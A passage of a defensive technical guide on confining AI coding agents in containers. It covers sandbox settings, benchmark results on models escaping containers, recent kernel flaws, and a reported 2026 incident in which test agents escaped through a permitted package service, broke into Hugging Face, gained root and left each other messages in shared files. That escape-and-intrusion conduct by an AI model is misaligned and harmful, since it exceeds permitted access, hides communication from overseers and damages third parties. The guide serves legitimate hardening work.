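The `mount` command is a poor test because it normally gives up by itself when its caller is not root. Calling the kernel directly from Python avoids this:

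```
python3 -c 'import ctypes, os
c = ctypes.CDLL(None, use_errno=True)
r = c.mount(b"none", b"/tmp", b"tmpfs", 0, None)
print(r, os.strerror(ctypes.get_errno()))'
```

It should print `-1 Operation not permitted`. If the call succeeds, it only covers `/tmp` inside a container that Docker is about to delete.

To check ptrace, the operator can list the process directories with `ls -d /proc/[0-9]*`, which should show only the command's own processes. If the list includes the harness or a system service, the container shares the host's process IDs. The operator should run all these checks through the harness, because a container started by hand may have different settings. They are also worth repeating after every launcher change or Docker upgrade.

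### Package installs and missing home directories

System packages belong in the image. Project packages can go in the project directory, for example in `node_modules` or a Python virtual environment, because that directory is writable. Installing them still requires a connection to the package registry, and the container doesn't have one.

According to OpenAI, Codex's cloud version installs dependencies in a setup phase with network access, then runs the agent in a second phase that is offline by default. OpenAI removes the configured secrets before the second phase starts. An operator can do the same on the example host by running `npm ci` in a first container that can reach the registry, then starting the agent's containers without a network. The first container should have the same user, capability and privilege settings as the agent's containers, because packages can run code during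 installation.

If the agent must install packages while running, the proxy can allow the registry's domain. Most package managers expect a proxy at a network address, not a Unix socket, so Anthropic suggests running a relay inside the container that listens on a local port and forwards traffic to the socket.

Some installs fail only because the tool cannot write its cache. UID 1003 may have no home directory in the image, so tools try to write to `/`. Setting `HOME=/tmp` fixes this, but the cache disappears with the container. Keeping the cache on a separate volume speeds up repeated installs without making other directories writable. Because `HOME` starts empty in each new container, Git also loses the setting that marks `/srv/project` as a safe directory, so that setting should go in the image's `/etc/gitconfig`.

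### Low ports and test servers

A server in this container can listen on port 80 without any capability, because Docker has let ordinary users open ports below 1024 in a container's own network namespace since version 20.10. Outside Docker, the simplest fix is usually to use port 8080 instead.

In a Restricted Kubernetes pod, lowering `net.ipv4.ip_unprivileged_port_start` lets processes with a nonzero UID bind to ports below 1024. Restricted allows this setting, which affects only the pod. Restricted also allows adding CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE, but this normally has no effect on a process with a nonzero UID. Kubernetes doesn't put the capability in the ambient set, so the process loses it at execve, and no_new_privs prevents the process from gaining it through file capabilities on the server's executable.

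A more common problem is that an agent starts a test server in one command and can't reach it from the next. In Claude Code's Linux sandbox, each command has its own private `localhost`, according to Anthropic. The example launch has the same problem because every command gets a new container. The agent can avoid it by starting the server and running the tests in the same command. For longer sessions, the launcher can keep one container running and start commands in it with `docker exec`, but the operator then has to check the limits on those commands too.

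### Debuggers

Older instructions for running gdb in Docker add CAP_SYS_PTRACE and turn off the seccomp filter. Some development container configurations have done the same, so their settings are worth checking. Neither change is normally needed on Linux 4.8 or later, where Docker's default filter allows ptrace and an ordinary user can debug a program that gdb starts.

gdb may still print a warning that it cannot turn off address randomization, a defence that places a program's memory at unpredictable addresses. The filter blocks that request, but debugging continues. The gdb command `set disable-randomization off` removes the warning. Attaching to a running server is still subject to Yama's rules, described earlier.

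In Codex, the filter blocks ptrace while the network is restricted, so gdb and strace fail. LeakSanitizer should fail too, which can make a passing C++ test suite look broken. Setting `ASAN_OPTIONS=detect_leaks=0` for that one run avoids the LeakSanitizer failure without turning off the sandbox. For gdb, a rule that requires approval for the specific debugging command is a narrower exception than turning on the network or removing the sandbox for the session. A debugger outside the sandbox can run anything, so someone should read each request.

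### Containers inside the sandbox

`docker` fails when a sandboxed agent tries to build container images. For Claude Code, Anthropic suggests listing the needed commands, such as `docker compose *`, as exceptions that run outside the sandbox. It also warns that Claude can edit the project's compose file, which specifies what Docker runs and which host directories it mounts. An exception for a single command can therefore give the agent access to the whole host.

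A separate build service is safer. The agent submits source code, and the service builds the image on another machine that can't access the developer's files. If the agent needs to start containers interactively, it can have its own Docker daemon in a virtual machine that holds only the project.

Running an agent's sandbox inside a container fails for a different reason. Bubblewrap can't mount a new `/proc` in an unprivileged container, so Claude Code's commands stop with an error. The `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting makes Bubblewrap reuse the container's `/proc`, which lets commands see other processes in the container. Adding CAP_SYS_ADMIN to the outer container might also make the sandbox work, but it would weaken the container, which is the stronger barrier.

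OpenAI recommends configuring the container to provide the isolation and then running Codex in its unrestricted mode, but only for trusted repositories. It warns that a malicious project can steal anything in a container set up this way, including Codex's own credentials. If the harness runs outside the container, as in the example launch, the agent can't reach those credentials.

### Telling the agent what failed

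When Cursor's engineers tested their sandbox, they found that agents often repeated a blocked command unchanged. They added the restriction responsible to the tool's output and, in some cases, a suggestion to ask for more permission. Haugland reports that agents then recovered much better and scored significantly higher on Cursor's internal tests, but gives no figures. A harness on the example host could add a line to each failed result, such as "this container has no network access except through the proxy".

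Cursor also reports that sandboxed agents stop 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones, because they need fewer approvals. The figure comes from the company's own product and doesn't measure security, but fewer interruptions give developers a practical reason to leave the sandbox on. Haugland wrote in February 2026 that about a third of requests on supported platforms ran in the sandbox.

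## What tests and incidents show about containing privilege escalation

Language models break out of containers most reliably when the operator has left an opening, such as the Docker socket or a writable host directory. Kernel flaws are harder to exploit, but several that became public in 2026 worked from an ordinary account with no capabilities. The agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 first reached the internet another way, through a package service they were allowed to contact.

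### Escapes in SandboxEscapeBench

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) introduces SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures how well models break out of containers. The researchers deliberately put a known weakness in each of its 18 scenarios. Four scenarios involve software that manages containers, such as Kubernetes; eight involve the container's settings or runtime; and six involve the kernel. The model gets a shell in a container and has to read the file `/flag.txt` on the host machine. The host is a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container still has no access to the researchers' own systems.

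The prompt includes an instruction to escape but doesn't identify which weakness to look for. In most scenarios the model starts as root in the container. It has network access, and nobody monitors it. Each model made five attempts at each scenario, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per attempt.

A security expert rated the scenarios from 1, for obvious mistakes in the settings, to 5, for flaws that take a specialist an hour or two to exploit. Two other experts gave similar ratings.

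| Difficulty | Weakness | What removes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Privileged container; Docker socket in the container; writable mount of the host's `/etc` | Leaving these out |
| 2 | CAP_SYS_ADMIN; the host's process IDs together with CAP_SYS_PTRACE; a Kubernetes account that may create pods | Dropping the capabilities; separate process IDs; no service account token |
| 3 | CAP_SYS_MODULE; CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH | Dropping the capability |
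| 3 | Two flaws in runc; three kernel flaws from 2016 and 2022 | Patching |
| 4 | Two Kubernetes flaws from 2019 and 2020 | Patching |
| 5 | A flaw in the container runtime CRI-O; kernel flaws in BPF and in packet sockets | Patching; for packet sockets, also dropping CAP_NET_RAW |

The last column is based on the rules in earlier sections, because the benchmark tests whether models can exploit a weakness, not which limits would have stopped them. Eight of the 18 weaknesses (the first three rows) are rights that an operator granted, and the `docker run` command in the previous section grants none of them.

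In the March 2026 results, the large models had high success rates at difficulties 1 and 2. At difficulty 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40 percent of attempts, and no model succeeded at difficulty 4 or 5. Across all scenarios, GPT-5 succeeded in 50 percent of attempts, Opus 4.5 in 49 percent, GPT-5.2 in 27 percent and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18 percent. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

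Marchand and colleagues report these rates by difficulty, so the kernel results have to be inferred. The kernel scenario with shared process IDs has difficulty 2, three others have difficulty 3, and the two with flaws in BPF and packet sockets have difficulty 5. Therefore, no model succeeded at those last two in the first round.

The researchers soon added newer models and raised the limit to 100 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at least once in every scenario. It failed in 14 of its 90 attempts, and in all 14 it had crashed the container or the virtual machine around it. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 failed in 30 to 32 attempts each. Some of the improvement over the first round probably comes from the larger limit, since success had already risen with the number of tokens. But AI companies have since released stronger models,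 and an operator should assume that a current one can use any of the 18 weaknesses.

### One surplus capability

In one scenario, a single extra capability let Opus 4.5 read a file on the host from inside a container. The container's capability mask was `00000000a80425ff`, whereas Docker's default is `00000000a80425fb`, and the extra bit is CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH. The model first created a device file for the host's disk, but the kernel refused to open it, as the control group's device rules should ensure. The model then found the extra capability and used it to read the host's file, which the mount namespace should have hidden. The attempt took 47 commands.

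The benchmark provides less evidence about agents that start under an ordinary UID. The BPF scenario is the closest case, since the model starts as UID 1000. During the scenario's development, Opus 4.5 became root in the container through another old kernel flaw instead of the intended one. It could then reach the host because the container also had CAP_SYS_ADMIN and no seccomp filter. Without CAP_SYS_ADMIN, its route from the container to the host would have failed, and the model would have had to find another.

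The success rates do not measure how often models escape from a patched, tightly configured container, because the benchmark has no such scenario. The models tried to escape because the prompt told them to. GPT-5.2's low score partly reflects unwillingness, since it gave up early in 92 percent of its failed attempts, often after asking for proof of authorization.

Models also found ways to escape that the researchers had not planned. Two of these used a network connection from the container to the virtual machine, which still accepted the default login of the software that created it. Dropping capabilities would not have prevented them, because opening an ordinary network connection requires none.

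### Known exploits against Docker's defaults

In *A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security* (2018), Lin, Lei and colleagues took 88 published exploits that worked on ordinary Linux and ran them in Docker containers with default settings. Fifty of them (57 percent) still worked. This is not the rate at which attackers escaped, because the set included attacks on web applications and servers. A container limits what an attacker can reach after taking over a faulty web application, but it does not repair the application.

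Of the 37 privilege escalation exploits, which are more relevant, 11 still gained root and broke the container's isolation, so the default container stopped 26, or 70 percent. Capabilities, seccomp and security modules such as SELinux and AppArmor did more to stop them than namespaces and control groups did. This is probably because a namespace mainly changes which resources a process can see, while an attack on the kernel needs only a system call that leads to the faulty code. A missing capability or a seccomp filter can prevent the process from reaching that code.

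All 11 successful exploits ended with the kernel giving the attacker's process root credentials and every capability. An empty bounding set does not prevent this, because the attacker changes the credentials inside the kernel instead of running a program. Lin and colleagues also warn that the limits depend on each other and that a process with many capabilities may be able to bypass a strict seccomp filter.

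The exploits date from 2016 and 2017. Linux and Docker have both changed since, so the comparison between the defences is more useful than the exact percentages.

*Towards Improving Container Security*, a 2021 study, examined 59 flaws in 11 container runtimes and found nine public exploits. All nine worked because part of the host had leaked into the container. The runc flaw of 2024 involved the same kind of leak, in that case an open host directory.

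### Three kernel disclosures in two weeks

One can object that careful settings achieve little, since an attacker who exploits one serious kernel flaw can disable every limit the kernel enforces. Three flaws disclosed between 29 April and 13 May 2026 support this objection, because each let an ordinary local user become root.

The first flaw, Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), let an unprivileged user write four bytes of their choice into the page cache's copy of any file they could read, according to the University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026). The page cache is the kernel's copy of file contents in memory, which all processes on a machine share. CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026) says the flaw affected every mainstream distribution with a kernel built since 2017.

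Kernel developers received a report of the Copy Fail vulnerability on 23 March and committed a fix on 1 April, according to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*. A working exploit was public within 24 hours of the disclosure on 29 April. CERT-EU wrote on 30 April that no distribution had yet shipped a fixed kernel. Operators who relied on package updates alone had no protection at that point.

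Dirty Frag followed on 7 May. Tok (2026), in *Another Universal Linux Local Privilege Escalation (LPE) Vulnerability*, reports that it became public early because an unrelated party broke the embargo. It consists of two flaws, one (CVE-2026-43284) in the code for IPsec, which encrypts network traffic, and the other (CVE-2026-43500) in the code for RxRPC, a protocol that the AFS network filesystem uses. Canonical's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* (2026) says that a local user could become root and that container escape might also be possible, although nobody had published an exploit for it.

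Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300) became public on 13 May and is in the same IPsec modules. Canonical's *Fragnesia Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* (2026) describes the same effects: a local user can gain root and may be able to escape a container.

These flaws required no capabilities on the host, so an agent process with five empty capability sets could have been able to exploit them. Whether other limits would have helped depends on how a process reaches the faulty code:

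| Flaw | Would blocking new user namespaces have helped? | Would a seccomp filter have helped? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy Fail | Probably not | Yes, if it refused AF_ALG sockets |
| Dirty Frag, IPsec part | Probably | Yes, if it refused new user namespaces |
| Dirty Frag, RxRPC part | No | Probably, if it refused RxRPC sockets |
| Fragnesia | Probably | Probably, if it refused new user namespaces |

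The table's user namespace entry for the RxRPC part comes from the advisory *Dirty Frag*, which states that this attack does not need a user namespace. The rest of the table is inferred from how Linux works, not from tests of the exploits. Setting up IPsec requires CAP_NET_ADMIN, which an ordinary user can normally get only inside a new user namespace. For this reason, a post on the EndeavourOS forum recommends disabling unprivileged user namespaces for DirtyClone (CVE-2026-43503), a later flaw in the same family.

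The evidence conflicts on whether Copy Fail also depended on a user namespace. The *Dirty Frag* advisory implies that it did. But the University of Toronto describes Copy Fail as available to any unprivileged local user, and programs reach the faulty module through AF_ALG sockets, which need no capability. An operator should therefore not have relied on a namespace restriction to stop it.

The sample filter from the section on seccomp blocks new user namespaces, so it would probably have blocked the IPsec routes. But it allows the `socket` call, so it would have needed two more rules to block AF_ALG and RxRPC sockets. A filter can do this because the socket type is a plain number among the call's arguments.

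The formula for file access, F ∧ W ∧ (P ∨ C) ∧ D ∧ M, helps explain why Copy Fail was so serious. The attacker opened a file only for reading, which the ordinary rules allowed, and the faulty code then changed the cached copy without checking for write access. A read-only mount, the file's permission bits and the attacker's lack of capabilities did not prevent the change. Only the filter (F) could have kept the process away from that code. The no_new_privs flag would not have been a reliable defence either, because a process already running as root might later use the altered file.

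### What fewer privileges still achieve

No setting makes a shared kernel safe, but with the wrong settings an attacker can escape without a usable kernel flaw. In SandboxEscapeBench, exposed Docker sockets and privileged containers were the easiest escapes, and patching the kernel would not have prevented them.

Fewer privileges also leave less kernel code within an agent's reach. This helps when a patch for one flaw leaves another open. According to Tenable's *Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300)*, the first patches for Dirty Frag did not fix Fragnesia, but blocking the affected modules protected against both. An operator who had installed the patch without blocking the modules was exposed again six days after Dirty Frag became public.

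Dropping CAP_NET_RAW keeps a process from reaching the packet-socket flaw in the benchmark, much as the limits described earlier would have done for the SMC-D and `fsconfig` flaws. This approach doesn't always work, because the ordinary limits left the code affected by Copy Fail reachable.

Blocking modules goes further than dropping capabilities because it applies to every process on the machine. Canonical warns that blocking modules to mitigate Dirty Frag breaks IPsec VPNs and AFS. A machine that only runs coding agents rarely needs either, so its operator could block such modules permanently instead of waiting for the next disclosure.

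Patching remains necessary. Ubuntu's automatic updates install a kernel fix within 24 hours of its release, but the old kernel keeps running until somebody reboots the machine. Agent hosts with long-running sessions therefore need scheduled reboots.

The other remedy is to give the agent a separate kernel. Marchand and colleagues recommend treating plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They also cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises using a virtual machine as the minimum, with a low-privilege container inside it. Virtual machines can fail too. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped from a virtual machine three times in a test by the security company Trail of Bits.

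A virtual machine still makes the host harder to reach. One kernel flaw may be enough for an attacker in a container to take over the host, but if the container runs inside a virtual machine, that flaw gives the attacker only the virtual machine. Reaching the host then takes a second flaw, in the virtualization software or the host's kernel.

### An exit through a permitted service

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, both with reduced safeguards, could exploit security flaws. The models' agents ran in isolated containers that were not supposed to have uncontrolled internet access, but the agents could contact Artifactory, a service on OpenAI's internal network, to install software packages.

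According to OpenAI's technical report, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory and reached the public internet on 8 July. They then looked for solutions to their test tasks, reasoned that Hugging Face might host them, and broke into parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July.

The first exit did not depend on local privileges. The agents' processes sent requests to Artifactory, which they were allowed to contact, and Artifactory sent requests to the internet using its own network access. An agent process with an unprivileged UID, no capabilities and a strict seccomp filter could have sent Artifactory the same requests. The Docker daemon creates a similar problem on a single machine, since it also acts with more rights than its callers have.

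Root access alone was not enough to reach the internet. On 9 July, two agents independently became root in the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. The second tried to reach the internet from there, but OpenAI's network controls refused the connection. The agent got out only by going through Artifactory.

Local privileges did matter at other points:

| Date | What the agents gained | Part played by local privileges |
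| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 July | Internet access from OpenAI's test environment | None: the route was a permitted service |
| 9 July | Root in the virtual machine around the sandbox | Not enough to pass the network controls |
| 11 July | Root on a Hugging Face production machine | The agent used Kubernetes access to enter a privileged workload |
| 12 July | A privileged pod with the host's files, in another Hugging Face cluster | The agent could create such a pod |
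| 19 July | Root on a machine in OpenAI's research cluster | The machine's kernel had a known flaw |

At Hugging Face, the path to root began with a worker process that handled datasets. An agent uploaded a dataset that made the worker return the contents of `/proc/self/environ`, which included production credentials. The ptrace access check does not prevent this, because a process may always read its own environment. Keeping those credentials out of the worker would have prevented the leak.

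Another agent later ran commands on such a worker and used its Kubernetes access to become root on the machine. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one pod to administrative and host-level access in several clusters. Kubernetes' Baseline standard forbids privileged pods and pods that mount the host's files, so enforcing it could have blocked the pod of 12 July. But an agent with full administrator rights could have changed the policy first.

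On 19 July, agents adapted an existing exploit for an already public kernel flaw (CVE-2026-53362), escaped from an Artifactory container and became root on the host machine, which let them move through the connected environment. On the same day, in a separate test run, agents using a different unreleased model found signing keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to become Artifactory administrators. According to OpenAI, they then became administrators of a Kubernetes cluster without needing the kernel flaw. OpenAI states that neither episode played a part in the attack on Hugging Face.

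Most of this account comes from OpenAI. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research also analysed the incident at OpenAI's request, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that they looked only at 7 to 13 July. The kernel exploit happened outside that period.

OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this research environment and moved all workloads there into microVMs, which address escapes like the one on 19 July. It is also addressing the exit on 8 July by adding network controls outside the sandbox that a compromised service should not be able to change.

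On the example host, the proxy is in the same position as Artifactory. The agent is launched with `--network none`, so its only connection to other machines is through the proxy's socket, and a flaw in the proxy could give it the proxy's network access and the repository credentials. The firewall can limit that network access by letting UID 1002, the proxy's account, connect only to the code repository and any package registry the project needs. These rules would still apply if an agent took over the proxy, as long as the proxy has no capabilities and cannot become root.

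The proxy should also accept as few kinds of request as possible. OpenAI had given its agents shared Artifactory credentials for installing packages, and the agents used them to leave each other messages in files. A service that only needs to deliver packages can refuse all uploads from agents. The example proxy has to accept pushes, but it can limit them to one repository and to branches that a person reviews before merging.
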